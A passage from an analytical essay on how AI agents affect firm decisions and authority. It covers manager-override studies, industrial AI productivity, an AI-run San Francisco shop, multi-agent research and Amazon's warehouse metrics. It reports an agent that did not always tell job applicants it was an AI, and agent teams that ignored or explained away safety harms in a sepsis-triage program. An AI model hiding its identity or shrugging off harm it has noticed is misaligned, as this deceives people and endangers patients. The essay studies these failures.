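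In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service workers, and found that managers who more often hired people the test had not recommended ended up with worse hires on average than managers with similar applicants to choose from. They concluded that these exceptions came more from bias or poor judgement than from useful knowledge about the applicants. An early version of the paper reports that the firms introduced the test at different times across 131 locations, and that it made new workers stay about 15% longer.

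This evidence is weaker than the trial with car parts, because nobody chose at random which managers could overrule the test. A manager who makes many exceptions may be hard to work for, in which case people would leave sooner no matter who was hired. How long people stay is also only one sign of a good hire. A firm might prefer an excellent worker who leaves after a year to a mediocre one who stays for two.

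Both studies are several years old and concern simpler software than today's agents, so they can't show what a buyer adds to a language model that reads emails and explains its advice. In the 2026 classroom experiment by Baek and colleagues, people improved on a language model's recommendations when they entered each order themselves, but they were playing a game and lacked a buyer's years of experience with the products.

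At the online fashion retailer Zalando, algorithms set most prices, but managers can change them. *Human Machine Interaction in Pricing* describes two experiments there with more than 700,000 products. In one, the company forecast profit margins to find products where managers' changes were likely to do badly, and blocked those changes. Some interventions improved results and others hurt them, and software could predict fairly well which ones would help. A company could use such predictions to keep its managers' good changes and block the bad ones, but software would then decide when managers may overrule it.

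Managers' workload also matters. The business school IESE reports on a study of seven sales campaigns at the fashion chain Zara, where a program recommended prices to managers. Most managers were more likely to depart from the recommendations when they had too many to check, whereas people who worry about rubber-stamping expect busy managers to approve everything. After Zara gave its managers clearer feedback on the revenue from their decisions, those who had overridden the program most followed it more often. Some of the overrides that looked like expert judgement were probably made in haste.

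### AI in American factories

An experiment with overrides isolates one decision, but a factory that adopts AI may also have to change its machines, inventories and jobs. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied the effect on whole businesses in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, using two US Census Bureau datasets. One is the 2021 factory survey behind the 22.8% figure for AI use, in which the average plant had about 170 employees and was 29 years old. The other covers about 55,000 manufacturing firms in 2012 and 2017, and the researchers tracked the growth of those that survived until 2021.

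McElheran and colleagues built an index of AI use from plant managers' reports. The managers said whether they used AI for six purposes, including production scheduling, quality control, maintenance and sales forecasting, and whether they had technologies such as machine vision. Plants one standard deviation higher on the index had 1.33% lower total factor productivity than similar plants, meaning they produced less from a given amount of labour, equipment and other inputs. When the researchers followed the same firms from 2012 to 2017, they found a loss of around 2%.

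These comparisons could still mislead if plants adopted AI for reasons that also affect productivity, so the researchers used managers' answers about obstacles to AI. Plants whose managers did not list a lack of AI expertise as an obstacle used about 8% more AI than the others. If such expertise affects productivity only by leading a plant to use more AI, then comparing the two groups is somewhat like assigning extra AI use at random. By this method, a one standard deviation increase in AI use lowered productivity by about 44% and cost the average plant about $11 million, roughly its entire annual profit.

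For most plants, a loss of 1% or 2% is a better guide than the 44%, which applies to plants that would use AI heavily only if they happened to have the expertise. These made up about 3% of the sample. They tended to have less of their information in digital form than the average plant, and were less likely to share a site with their company's headquarters. The method also assumes that plants whose managers report no shortage of AI skills are not better or worse run in other ways. McElheran and colleagues tested this in small-batch workshops and single-plant firms, where the expertise did not lead to more use of AI. It had no clear link to productivity there either, which supports the assumption but does not prove it.

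Some of the losses seem to come from reorganising. As plants used more AI, they held more half-finished goods between production steps, bought more robots and employed fewer workers. Plants at least 25 years old had the largest losses. Many of them dropped management methods that had worked well, such as reviewing performance figures with shop-floor workers and making sure everybody knew the production targets. When a factory installs a program to predict faults, its managers may see less reason to ask workers on the line what keeps going wrong, and the factory can lose a good deal of knowledge.

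These dropped methods account for about a third of the older plants' losses when measured on a logarithmic scale, which allows for the way losses compound. McElheran and colleagues put the share at roughly half by comparing an estimated loss of 32% from that cause with a total loss of 68%. But a plant that has already lost 32% of its productivity has to lose more than half of what remains to bring its total loss to 68%.

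Results improved over the following years. Firms that used AI in production by 2017 and were still in business in 2021 had faster growth in sales, employment and output per worker. One standard deviation more AI use was associated with 0.8% growth in employment, while employment in manufacturing as a whole fell by 1.5%. These figures leave out firms that closed. If ten of 100 equally large firms close and the other 90 grow by 5%, the group as a whole shrinks by 5.5%. The data also end too early to show when the average firm made up its losses.

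Younger businesses lost less or gained, as did those that aimed to grow by entering new markets. Plants that make few products in large volumes had a smaller initial loss, presumably because AI can more easily predict what they will do. Labour productivity was about 40% higher at plants that didn't use AI but belonged to a firm that used it elsewhere. That estimate comes from the same kind of method as the 44% loss, so it is similarly uncertain.

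Large carmakers only partly fit this pattern. They have many plants that can learn from each other, but many of those plants are old and depend on workers noticing problems. BMW's Regensburg plant builds high volumes, yet hardly any two of its cars are the same. The survey measured whether plants used AI, not whether AI made decisions, and it came before today's agents. But "AI isn't plug-and-play," as McElheran said in MIT Sloan's *The ‘productivity paradox’ of AI adoption in manufacturing firms*, and agents are likely to need at least as much reorganisation as the older systems.

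### A shop with an AI manager

None of these studies put AI in charge of a business. Andon Labs, a startup that looks for weaknesses in AI agents by letting them run small businesses, did this with Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, the company leased the premises for three years and asked an agent called Luna to set up a profitable shop there. Luna could go online and had a company payment card and $100,000 to spend. Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, which has since released stronger models.

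Andon Market opened on 1 April 2026, Pirate Wires reports. Luna, its AI agent, chose the books, candles and prints on the shelves, set prices and opening hours, and hired staff, sometimes after a single phone call of five to 15 minutes. It did not always tell applicants it was an AI unless they asked. In Andon Market's post *On Running a Real Business*, Luna writes that it makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and turns to what it calls the Board when a tool breaks or it is unsure about strategy.

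In August, *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026) reported in TIME on Luna's first dismissal of an employee, who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. People at Andon Labs took part in nearly every step, although the headline suggests that an AI made the decision and carried it out.

Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. According to *What Happens When AI is in Charge?* (2026), a summary of the TIME report by the American workplace consultancy Employment Practices Solutions, a member of Andon Labs' staff asked Luna to find and review the forgotten handbook. Luna noticed the employee's repeated lateness and advised a formal warning. The staff member replied that the employee had already received several warnings in person and that something seemed to go wrong on every shift the employee worked, and asked Luna to consider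 whether the employee was "really the right fit". Luna recommended dismissal only after this exchange, and people at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

Andon Labs more or less pointed Luna to the answer with what the company itself called a "leading question". Luna then recommended dismissing the employee, and people made the decision. Lukas Petersson, the company's co-founder, said that a human boss would probably have dismissed the employee much sooner.

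Accounts differ on how strict Luna had been before. The Next Web reports that it had issued warnings and arranged extra training for months, while Employment Practices Solutions reports that it had told employees not to worry about being late. Both could be true if Luna forgot its warnings as well as its policy. An employee under such a manager can't know which rules apply. A simple non-AI program that counts late arrivals and alerts somebody after the third would have dealt with the problem months earlier.

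Luna made other mistakes. The day after the opening, it lost the staff rota and emailed every employee to ask whether anyone could come in. It ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put the surplus 999 up for sale. It also chose a painter in Afghanistan to paint the shopfront.

In June, two visitors from the psychiatry department of a Boston hospital tried to buy something. Customers order by talking to Luna on a telephone in the shop, but Luna was offline. The employee there didn't have permission to accept cash, a card or an online payment. The visitors exchanged emails with Luna for about two weeks before two mugs arrived, broken. An employee allowed to take money could have finished the sale in a minute.

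According to ONT's *Time* (2026), a Belarusian broadcaster's summary of the TIME report, the shop's balance fell from $100,000 to $61,200 in five months, or about $7,800 a month. At that rate, the remaining money would last another eight months. The actual loss may be smaller, because some of the money could have gone into shelves and stock that Luna could still sell. New shops also often lose money at first, and Andon Labs did not open a second one with a human manager for comparison. Still, the outlook had not improved by September. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) pointed readers to a local news site's report that the shop had no customers and was losing money fast. Schäfer, in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*, also reported losses but said the employees were satisfied.

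People did work that the shop might otherwise have had to pay for. Andon Labs formally employs the staff, with guaranteed pay and full legal protection, and said it would step in if Luna made an illegal or unethical decision. Its employees also prompted Luna when it neglected something. Fair accounts would include the hours they spent on this.

Andon Labs had reported earlier, in its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit, even though its staff regularly intervened. The agents handled small tasks well but planned poorly and often put pleasing customers ahead of profit. At a shop in Anthropic's office, employees similarly talked the AI shopkeeper into selling tungsten cubes at a heavy loss. In a second phase, the shopkeeper got a newer model and better tools for tracking customers and stock. The Next Web reports that revenue then improved and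 loss-making weeks largely disappeared, though the agent remained naive about contracts and impostors. Some of the improvement may have come from the record-keeping tools, which suggests that companies can partly make up for an agent's poor memory with ordinary software.

### Skyfall's plan to buy a company

PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026) reports that the startup Skyfall AI planned to buy a small software or online retail business for up to $1 million and, as an experiment, give its AI control of pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations. People would handle only legal and regulatory duties, such as signing the purchase documents, setting up bank accounts and filing taxes. Skyfall, which announced the plan in July 2026, wanted to double the acquired business's revenue within six months and promised to report any failures publicly.

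As of early December, Skyfall does not appear to have announced a purchase. Even if it had bought a company on the day it published the plan, the six months would not end until January 2027. The plan therefore provides no evidence yet about whether an AI can run a business.

Skyfall's software simulates many possible decisions and predicts their effects on the business. According to Gizmodo, the company first tested its approach in RollerCoaster Tycoon, a video game about running a theme park. Its chief executive, Sam Pasupalak, said the AI's success there gave the team confidence that it could operate inside a simulated business. The AI can retry the game without limit, and a few hundred lines of code determine how many visitors return after a price rise, but a real business that raises prices may lose customers permanently. After the first purchase, Skyfall might automate businesses worth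 tens of millions of dollars, perhaps in 2027.

Revenue is also a poor measure of success. Suppose an online shop sells 10,000 lamps a year for $30 each, and each lamp costs the shop $20. Its revenue is $300,000 and its profit, before other costs, is $100,000. If an AI cuts the price to $21 and the shop sells 30,000 lamps, revenue rises to $630,000 but profit falls to $30,000. Skyfall could therefore meet its target and leave the company much worse off.

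BetaKit's *They helped pioneer deep learning in Canada* reports that the first company would have no more than five employees or contractors, and that Skyfall would offer them a "generous departure package". UNLEASH (2026), a publication for human resources managers, objects that such a business contains very little organisation. It has no middle managers who might misunderstand a decision when passing it on, and no team that ignores a policy because nobody explained it. In a large company, much of a chief executive's work is getting hundreds or thousands of people to act on a decision. Pasupalak accepts that his software can't manage the human relationships in a business. If Skyfall removes the employees of the company it buys, the experiment will not test that part of the job.

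### Why teams of agents check less

Large companies are likely to use agents in groups, with each agent doing part of the work. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning AI Teams* that several agents can catch fewer mistakes than one, although several people often catch more than one person does.

In one test, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The instructions asked for a program that catches at least 95% of cases and costs no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis. Reaching the 95% target means treating at least 27 of them, which brings the average cost to at least $1,445 per patient. An average of $1,000 covers treatment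 for only 14 people, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

Srinivasan and colleagues gave the task either to one agent or to a team of nine, in which a project manager divided the work among eight programmers. All the agents in a team used the same language model. The researchers tried five of Anthropic's models and ran most combinations about 30 times. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, programs written by teams missed 16 or 17 more sepsis patients out of 28 than programs written by one agent, a gap of 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only one to five points for the two weaker models.

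More capable models do not always do worse in teams. In a second test, the agents wrote a program that recommends news articles, and had to choose between popular articles and accurate ones. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, three points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A company could therefore test one agent, or a team on one job, and learn little about how the team will do on a different job.

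To find the cause, the researchers had another language model read the agents' records. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished sepsis program on real data, and so less likely to notice that it missed patients. When they did notice, they were less likely to fix it. Agents in teams often worked only on their own module and ignored the problem, explained it away or left it to others. Once the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it, the single agent's average advantage across the models shrank from 24 points to four. In the news test, the same behaviour appeared but explained the gap much less well.

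Several obvious remedies failed to close the gap reliably. The researchers had agents review each other's work, told them to look for safety problems when reviewing, and told every programmer they were personally responsible for the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped some models. The best results came from making one of the eight programmers a safety lead, responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any file. Having the project manager write a document on safety before dividing up the work also helped.

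| Arrangement in the sepsis test | Cases caught, compared with the basic team |
|---|---|
| One agent | +24 percentage points |
| Team with a group chat | +13 points, not statistically significant |
| Team with a safety document | +15 points |
| Team with a safety lead | +26 points |
| Team with both a document and a lead | +32 points |

The safety lead was responsible for looking at the whole system and had the power to change it. Suppose one agent at a carmaker writes the code for a window motor and another writes the code for the sensor that should stop the window when a hand is in the way. Each part can pass its own test while nobody tests the two together. A carmaker could make a human engineer responsible for the combined test, but the engineer would also need time to run it and the authority to delay the release.

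The teams also tended to do better than the single agent on the business measure, because a program saves $3,500 for every patient it discharges instead of treating. An executive who saw only the costs might conclude that nine agents were better than one. Whether a company does better when AI decides can therefore depend on whether it measures the harm as carefully as the savings.

Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models, so the results may not hold for other companies' models. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, though the findings are not flattering to the company. The researchers also made it impossible to meet both goals. At a carmaker, safety and cost often conflict less sharply, and an agent that finds a fault may be able to fix it for almost nothing.

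### Judging a carmaker by a shop or a simulation

A small shop or a simulation can show that a failure is possible. Luna forgot a rule it had written, and teams of agents failed to test what they had built. A carmaker that gives agents long tasks therefore has good reason to keep its rules outside the agents' memory and to have someone test the whole product. But neither case shows how often the carmaker's own agents would fail, because they may have a newer model, better records and stricter limits, and they will do different work.

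Some of the weaknesses seen in the shop may be smaller at a carmaker. Luna had to invent a business from nothing, while an agent that orders door seals at BMW would have years of data, a fixed list of suppliers and a planner to ask. Other weaknesses would matter more. The 999 spare toilet seat covers cost Andon Labs little and hurt nobody, but a similar mistake in an airbag order could stop a production line, and a mistake in the airbags' design could kill somebody years later.

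Carmakers can test AI ordering on their own parts instead of relying on results from shops or simulations. They could repeat the trial at the car-parts retailer, which comes close to their own situation. A carmaker could choose half of its parts at random, let the agent order them within limits, leave the other half to planners, and compare the costs of stock and stoppages after six months. The trial should include both new and old parts, since people may do better with the new ones. It should also count the cost of introducing the system, because the American factories lost productivity even where the software may have worked.

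The agents that BMW reportedly wants at board level in 2028 will be much harder to judge. Suppose 60% of a board's big decisions turn out well, and an agent could raise that to 65%. By the usual statistical standards, researchers would need almost 1,500 decisions with the agent and as many without it to have a good chance of detecting the difference. A purchasing department makes that many decisions in a few days, but a board that makes 20 big decisions a year would need over 70 years for each group.

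BMW could test an agent by having it write down its advice on current decisions before the board meets, and keeping that advice sealed until the results are known. This would be a better test than asking about old decisions, such as whether the company should have relied so heavily on China in 2018. A language model has probably read about what has happened to carmakers in China since then, so good advice on that question would prove very little.

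## Who gains and who loses authority inside the firm?

When a company hands decisions to software, authority often moves to the people who set the software's aims and limits. Workers tend to lose authority where software measures and ranks them, and to gain it where they can use software to solve problems they used to take to a manager. Managers can gain or lose authority. Theories of the firm help explain why similar technology has different effects. Amazon's warehouses are the best-documented case.

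### Why a boss follows advice

Aghion and Tirole analyse real authority with a mathematical model of a boss and an adviser. The boss has the formal authority to choose one of several projects, and both of them study the projects first. The boss finds out what each project is worth with probability E, and the adviser with probability e. If the boss knows, the boss picks their own favourite, whatever the adviser thinks. If only the adviser knows, the boss accepts the adviser's recommendation. The adviser's choice therefore prevails with probability

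(1 − E) × e

Suppose a purchasing manager has formal authority over the choice of supplier and knows the best one with probability 0.6. A planner knows the best one with probability 0.7, and the planner's choice prevails only when the manager doesn't know. The manager therefore decides in 60% of cases, and the planner's choice prevails in 0.4 × 0.7 = 28%. In the other 12%, neither knows enough and nothing happens. The company then replaces the planner with software that finds its best option 95% of the time. The manager comes to rely on it and now studies only enough to know the answer in 20% of cases. The software's choice prevails in 0.8 × 0.95 = 76% of cases, although the manager's formal authority hasn't changed.

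If the manager had kept studying as much as before, the software's choice would have prevailed in only 38% of cases. Most of its extra influence comes from the manager studying less.

The manager has a good reason to study less. Let B be the profit from the manager's favourite option, and α the share of that profit the manager can expect from the adviser's favourite. The benefit of being informed is then

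(1 − αe) × B

This shrinks as the adviser gets better. Suppose the effort a manager needs to learn a little more is proportional to how much they already know. E then falls from 0.6 to 0.2 if α is about 93%, but only to about 0.48 if α is 50%, in which case the software's choice prevails 49% of the time.

The manager can go badly wrong by misjudging α. If the manager studies only as much as a 93% match would justify, but the true figure is 50%, the company gets on average 58% of the highest possible profit, compared with 73% if the manager knew the true figure and studied accordingly. Software has no interests of its own, so a poor match usually comes from the aims people gave it or from how its supplier trained it. For example, if an analyst entered too low a cost for missing parts, that mistake shapes most of the manager's orders.

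The model makes the strong assumptions that people know either everything or nothing about the projects, and that the adviser's favourite never harms the boss. An uninformed boss therefore accepts the recommendation, since picking a project blindly could be disastrous. Aghion and Tirole point out that if the adviser might favour a project that loses money, the boss should ask for evidence that rules this out before agreeing. The Zara study also showed that real managers do not always accept advice when they are short of time.

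In the model, a subordinate who expects the boss to interfere has less reason to study, so a boss may do better by not interfering. Software doesn't work less thoroughly because a manager checks its output. One of the main arguments for leaving a human adviser alone therefore doesn't apply to software, though checking still takes up the manager's valuable time.

Aghion and Tirole also consider an arrangement much like acting within limits, in which the adviser can start a project without approval and the boss can stop it later at a cost. Suppose cancelling an order costs €5,000, and the manager finds that another supplier would have been €3,000 cheaper. It makes sense to let the order stand, but if this happens 200 times a year, the company loses €600,000. To avoid the loss, somebody has to change the software's limits or aims in advance, so the right to change them becomes more valuable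 than the right to cancel.

### Does software move decisions up or down?

A company can also give the software to the boss. Suppose the planner keeps the job, and the purchasing manager gets a program that compares every supplier and raises E from 0.6 to 0.9. The planner's choice then prevails in 0.1 × 0.7 = 7% of cases, down from 28%. The planner has less reason to look for good suppliers, since the manager will usually decide. If the two want very different things, the planner may also stop passing on information that would help the manager overrule the planner.

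In another theory, people solve common problems themselves and refer rare ones to their managers. Training workers to solve more problems costs money but saves managers' time. Bloom, Garicano and colleagues (2010) build on this idea in *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization*. If information becomes easier to get, workers can solve more problems themselves and decisions move down, but if communication becomes easier, workers can ask managers more often and managers decide more.

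Suppose each worker meets ten problems a day, solves eight and asks a manager about two. Each question takes 24 minutes, so a manager with an eight-hour day can help ten workers. If a better database lets workers solve nine problems, the manager can help 20. If a messaging system instead cuts each question to 12 minutes, the manager can also help 20. But the firm may then save on training, so that workers can solve only six problems. The manager can then help only ten workers again, and those workers decide less than they did before.

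Bloom and his co-authors tested this with data on firms in the United States and seven European countries. Plant managers had more autonomy where the firm used enterprise resource planning, software that combines a company's data on orders, stock and finances. Shop-floor workers had more autonomy where they used computer-aided design and manufacturing software, and their plant managers supervised more people. Both groups had less autonomy where firms had data networks, which make communication easier. If software mainly helped headquarters check on its plants, the planning systems should have reduced plant managers' autonomy too.

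These are mostly correlations, and a firm that trusts its plant managers may be more willing to buy them software. To get closer to cause and effect, the researchers used each firm's distance from the German birthplace of SAP, the leading seller of planning systems, because firms nearby were more likely to adopt one. They also used differences in telecommunication costs between countries. Both methods strengthened the results, but firms near SAP might differ in other ways that affect how much headquarters delegates.

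AI agents make it easier both to get information and to communicate. A plant manager who can ask a language model to explain a contract relies less on headquarters, while executives who can have an agent summarise every plant's orders each morning rely less on plant managers. The theory therefore gives no single prediction for AI, and the data are from long before language models. A company probably has considerable control over who gains authority, through its decisions about who gets the agents and what the agents can see.

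### AI that advises and AI that does the work

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, Ide and Talamàs (2023) extend this theory to ask who gains from AI. They distinguish non-autonomous AI, which only gives advice, from autonomous AI, which can also do the work. In their model, people with less knowledge do routine work, and people with more knowledge help them with problems they can't solve.

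Non-autonomous AI is best for the least knowledgeable people, because it helps them with hard problems without competing for their jobs. The most knowledgeable people prefer autonomous AI, because it can do routine work under their supervision. In one of the paper's illustrations, helping with a problem takes half as long as a worker spends on it. An expert could then supervise three or four agents that solve 42.5% of problems by themselves, or 13 agents that solve 85%. A government that restricts autonomous AI would reduce inequality, but it would also reduce total output.

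The effect on people in the middle depends on how capable the AI is. If autonomous AI knows about as much as a routine worker, some workers move up into problem-solving, but those who stay in routine work get help from less knowledgeable people than before, because the best experts are busy with the AI agents. If the AI knows as much as the problem-solvers, the least expert of them move down into routine work. Anyone who knows as much as the AI always earns less than before.

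Ide and Talamàs assume that there is enough work for everyone and that the AI knows less than the best experts. If computing power instead exceeds the opportunities to use it, everyone who knows less than the AI becomes unemployed, and a few experts handle the problems it can't solve. If the AI matches the best experts, those experts lose too. AI models have become much more capable since the paper first appeared, so these cases deserve more attention than they did then.

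Ide and Talamàs cite some evidence that AI advice helps workers. In a study of a large American company's customer support centre, an AI assistant made less skilled staff considerably more productive and had little effect on experienced ones. But gains in productivity or pay are different from gains in authority. A support worker who solves twice as many problems by reading out the assistant's answers may decide less than before. Ide and Talamàs's model leaves out monitoring and discipline, which many managers spend much of their time on.

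### Targets and discipline at Amazon

Amazon employs about 29% of American warehouse workers and leads the industry in algorithmic management, according to CUED's *Pain Points* (2023), a University of Illinois Chicago study. Much of what its software does is simple counting and timing, which doesn't require AI. But Amazon's example shows how workers can lose authority when a company can measure nearly everything they do.

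The most detailed account is the Senate HELP Committee's *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), written by the committee's majority staff under Senator Bernie Sanders. Nearly 500 workers shared their experiences, and staff interviewed 135 people. Amazon supplied 285 documents, far fewer than the committee wanted, so the report relies heavily on workers' evidence. Those who came forward may have had worse experiences than most.

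Amazon's systems track three things for workers who use a computer at their station:

- The "rate" is the number of tasks completed per hour. Workers reported expected rates of up to 350 items an hour for placing goods in storage, up to 450 for picking them out and 600 for sealing small packages. At 600 an hour, a worker seals a package every six seconds, or 5,400 in a ten-hour shift with an hour's break.
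- "Takt time" is the time between scanning one item and the next. One worker had to average 13 seconds over a whole shift, including any time spent stretching, going to the toilet or waiting for a machine to restart.
- "Unknown idle time" is time without recorded work and without a reason that Amazon accepts.

One internal record shows how a manager used the third measure. In December 2023 a worker had 48 minutes of unknown idle time in one morning and said they had needed the toilet several times. The manager excused 14 minutes for walking there and back, and gave the worker a written warning for the other 34. Software measured the time, but the manager decided which minutes counted and could have excused them all. Under Amazon's procedure, repeated warnings can lead to dismissal.

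Amazon told the committee that it compares the speed of workers who do the same job at the same site and may discipline the slowest 5%, though it says few lose their jobs. In a team of 200, the slowest 5% is ten people, even if everybody works 10% faster. In 2020 the procedure applied only to people who also worked at half the expected rate or less, which would protect most of the ten, but the committee could not establish whether that condition still held.

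Amazon replied that its expectations are reasonable because they reflect what a site's team achieves, adjusted for things such as the season. Basing expectations on the team's results makes impossible targets less likely, but gives workers little control over the pace. A worker who speeds up to avoid a warning slightly raises the standard for everyone else, even if nobody at the site decides that the team should work faster. Amazon also said that employees can see their own performance at any time, but Fairwork (2024), a research project on working conditions, describes an Amazon worker who has to reach an acceptable rate and does not really know how the company calculates it.

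Accounts from Europe conflict in a similar way. *In Europe, Too, Amazon’s Warehouses Are a Dystopia* (2026), an article in the American socialist magazine Jacobin, reports on visits to warehouses in Germany and Poland. Managers there said workers were well paid and supported, while workers described surveillance, relentless targets and pressure not to organise.

Amazon's workers have ways to object. The company says it acted on more than 200,000 reports and suggestions in 2023 from an app where employees can report hazards. But reporting a hazard gives a worker less power than pulling the rope gives a Toyota worker, because somebody else decides whether anything changes. Amazon's workers can inform the company, but they have little power to set or refuse the pace of work, or to reverse a warning, except where the law or a union gives them more.

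### Do the targets injure people?

Workers who could set their own pace might slow down when something hurts, so Amazon's injury rates are a possible sign that losing that authority harms them. The Senate HELP Committee found that the injury rate in Amazon's warehouses was nearly double the rate in other companies' warehouses in every year from 2017 to 2023. *Failure to Deliver* (2025), by the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of trade unions, puts the gap at 66% in 2024.

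In a survey by the Chicago researchers, 41% of Amazon's warehouse workers said they had been injured on the job (Prism, *A new report found that 41% of Amazon workers have been injured*, 2023). More than two thirds had taken unpaid time off to recover from pain or exhaustion (Day, *Half of Amazon’s warehouse workers are injured after just 3 years*, 2023). These figures would be more informative if they could be compared with answers from workers at other companies.

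Amazon objects that it should be compared with other large warehouses, since the buildings in its comparison have 1,400 employees on average. It also says that while its delivery speeds have risen, its worldwide rate of recordable injuries (those that need more than basic first aid) fell by 43% over six years and by 14% in 2025 alone. The union coalition's American figures fell less, from 6.6 injuries per 100 full-time workers in 2020 to 6.0 in 2024, with a peak of 7.9 in 2021. The two sets of figures cover different places and years, so both may be right.

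Neither side's figures isolate the effect of the targets. Amazon's warehouses may report more injuries because of their machinery, the goods they handle or how carefully they record accidents. Faster delivery doesn't show that people work faster either, because Amazon has moved its goods closer to customers.

Amazon researchers looked for a causal link in an internal study called Project Soteria. According to the Senate HELP Committee, they recommended changes to speed-related discipline and time off, but Amazon's leaders rejected the recommendations. Amazon says its economists checked the study and found it flawed, and that the company never used it. Amazon also cites a Washington State judge who ruled, after six weeks of testimony, that the state had not shown the company's pace of work to be hazardous. Amazon says the ruling was upheld on appeal, while ABC News' *Senate report alleges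 Amazon rejected warehouse safety recommendations due to productivity concerns* reported in December 2024 that regulators were appealing.

Amazon temporarily stopped disciplining workers for speed in March 2020, during the pandemic. Injuries were lower that year than in 2021, as one would expect if the discipline contributed to them. But the pandemic also changed what people ordered, how many workers Amazon hired and how they worked. Amazon could test the effect of its speed targets much better by relaxing them at randomly chosen warehouses for a year and comparing injuries and output with the rest. Amazon's high injury rate is well established, and the targets are a plausible but unproven cause.

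### When workers gain discretion

The same kind of measurement can serve workers better. Amazon says algorithms now direct employees to pick and store goods between mid-thigh and shoulder height, which has reduced the cumulative forces on the lower back by an average of 5% and on the shoulder by 7%. But the software still determines where employees reach.

Workers gain discretion when they can ask the software their own questions and act on the answers. At BMW's Dingolfing plant, a maintenance worker can ask Factory Genius about a broken machine instead of waiting for a specialist. If the worker knows that one of its suggestions won't work because a colleague replaced that part last week, they can try another. The design software in the study by Bloom and colleagues was similarly associated with greater autonomy for shop-floor workers.

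A company could use the assistant to control workers without changing the answers it gives. If BMW recorded every suggestion and asked workers to justify each one they ignored, many would follow the software even when they knew better. Workers who want to use their own judgment therefore have reason to care about what the company records as well as what the software can do. So do managers, since their bosses could see the same records.

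### What happens to managers

Amazon's first-line managers have authority over workers but little freedom in how they use it. The Senate HELP Committee found that at several warehouses, a program called Apollo lists the checks a manager must carry out each day. The manager asks a worker to name their target and compares it with their current speed. Another check is whether the worker can read the screen in less than a second. Managers have to speak to the slowest workers on every shift, and one manager said her bosses confronted her if she didn't. The committee doesn't know how many warehouses use the system.

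These managers still have some authority. Amazon's policy forbids prizes for working faster, yet some warehouses held contests in which the fastest workers won vending machine coins or extra unpaid time off. When headquarters paused discipline for speed, managers found other ways to discipline people. An internal team noticed that they gave more warnings for behaviour, attendance and safety.

It is much harder to tell whether AI is reducing the number of managers. Suppose a company has 1,200 workers and 120 supervisors, and cuts the supervisors to 80. Each supervisor now has 15 workers instead of ten, and can give each of them two hours and 40 minutes a week instead of four hours. There are at least three ways this might work:

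| How the company copes | What changes | Who gains authority |
|---|---|---|
| Workers use AI to solve more problems | They ask supervisors fewer questions | Workers |
| Software assigns and checks the work | Supervisors handle only the cases it flags | Whoever sets the software's rules |
| Nobody replaces the lost supervision | Questions wait longer and checks get thinner | Workers, but mostly by default |

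The third case does not involve AI. In Aghion and Tirole's model, overloaded bosses lose real authority to their subordinates because they have less time to study each decision. A cost-cutting programme that overloads managers can therefore give workers more freedom, at least until something goes wrong and headquarters tightens the rules.

All three companies would report the same cut in management, and all three might mention AI when they announced it, so readers couldn't tell from the announcement whether AI was the cause. BMW's planned management cut has the same problem. To identify the effect of AI, researchers would need to compare similar departments that introduced it at different times, and count the questions, approvals and warnings that each supervisor handled before and after. If a company cut the same share of managers in departments without AI, that would be good evidence that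 costs were the main reason.

Job advertisements provide limited evidence about the top and bottom of the office hierarchy. Ide and Talamàs cite research that found a marked fall in American advertisements for entry-level office jobs after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and a rise in those for executives and other highly knowledgeable staff. This fits their prediction for AI that can do routine work. But interest rates were also rising sharply at the time, and companies that want to save money often stop hiring beginners first. The comparison also provides little evidence about the managers in between.

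A manager can also gain freedom and lose authority at the same time, which may explain some of the mixed answers in the OECD survey. A manager who no longer has to draw up the rota has more time for other decisions but less real authority over the rota.

### What technology suppliers can change

A company's software may come from a supplier that none of its managers or workers can overrule. How much power this gives the supplier depends on how easily the company can switch to another. Ide and Talamàs quote a 2024 survey by Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, which found that most large companies were designing their applications so that they could switch language models by changing little more than the connection. When switching is that easy, competition limits what a model's developer can demand.

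Agents are harder to replace than the models they run on. An agent that orders parts needs written instructions, a spending limit, access to the company's stock records and a log of what it did. If all of this is on one AI supplier's platform, the company has to rebuild it elsewhere before it can leave.

Suppose a company pays €1 million a year for its agents and plans five years ahead. If switching models costs €100,000, mostly for testing the new one, the developer can raise its price by only about €20,000 a year before the company would save money by switching. If leaving the whole platform costs €3 million, the platform's owner can raise its price by up to about €600,000 a year. For carmakers that rely on Microsoft, the cost of leaving would depend on their contracts and how much they build on its platform.

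Besides charging more, the software supplier gains authority when it can change how the software decides. The sepsis test gave very different results with different models. A new version of a model could likewise change which suppliers' replies an agent approves and which it passes to a person, even if nobody at the company has changed the instructions.

The company can protect itself by running each new version on a few hundred old cases before using it on new ones. If the old version approved 95% of replies and the new one approves 98%, somebody should look at the extra 3% and decide whether a person still needs to see them. This works only while the company can refuse the update. If the supplier withdraws the old version, the company has to accept the new one, change its instructions or find another supplier. A company that runs a downloadable model on its own computers can keep the old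 version as long as it likes, but has to maintain it.

Testing also requires people who can recognise a bad decision. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, E has to stay well above zero. A carmaker that lets its last experienced planners go may save on salaries for years before it needs those planners again, and then find that only the supplier's engineers understand how it orders parts. It could avoid this by having planners keep ordering a small share of the parts themselves, including some difficult ones.

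## Which company decisions must people make by law?

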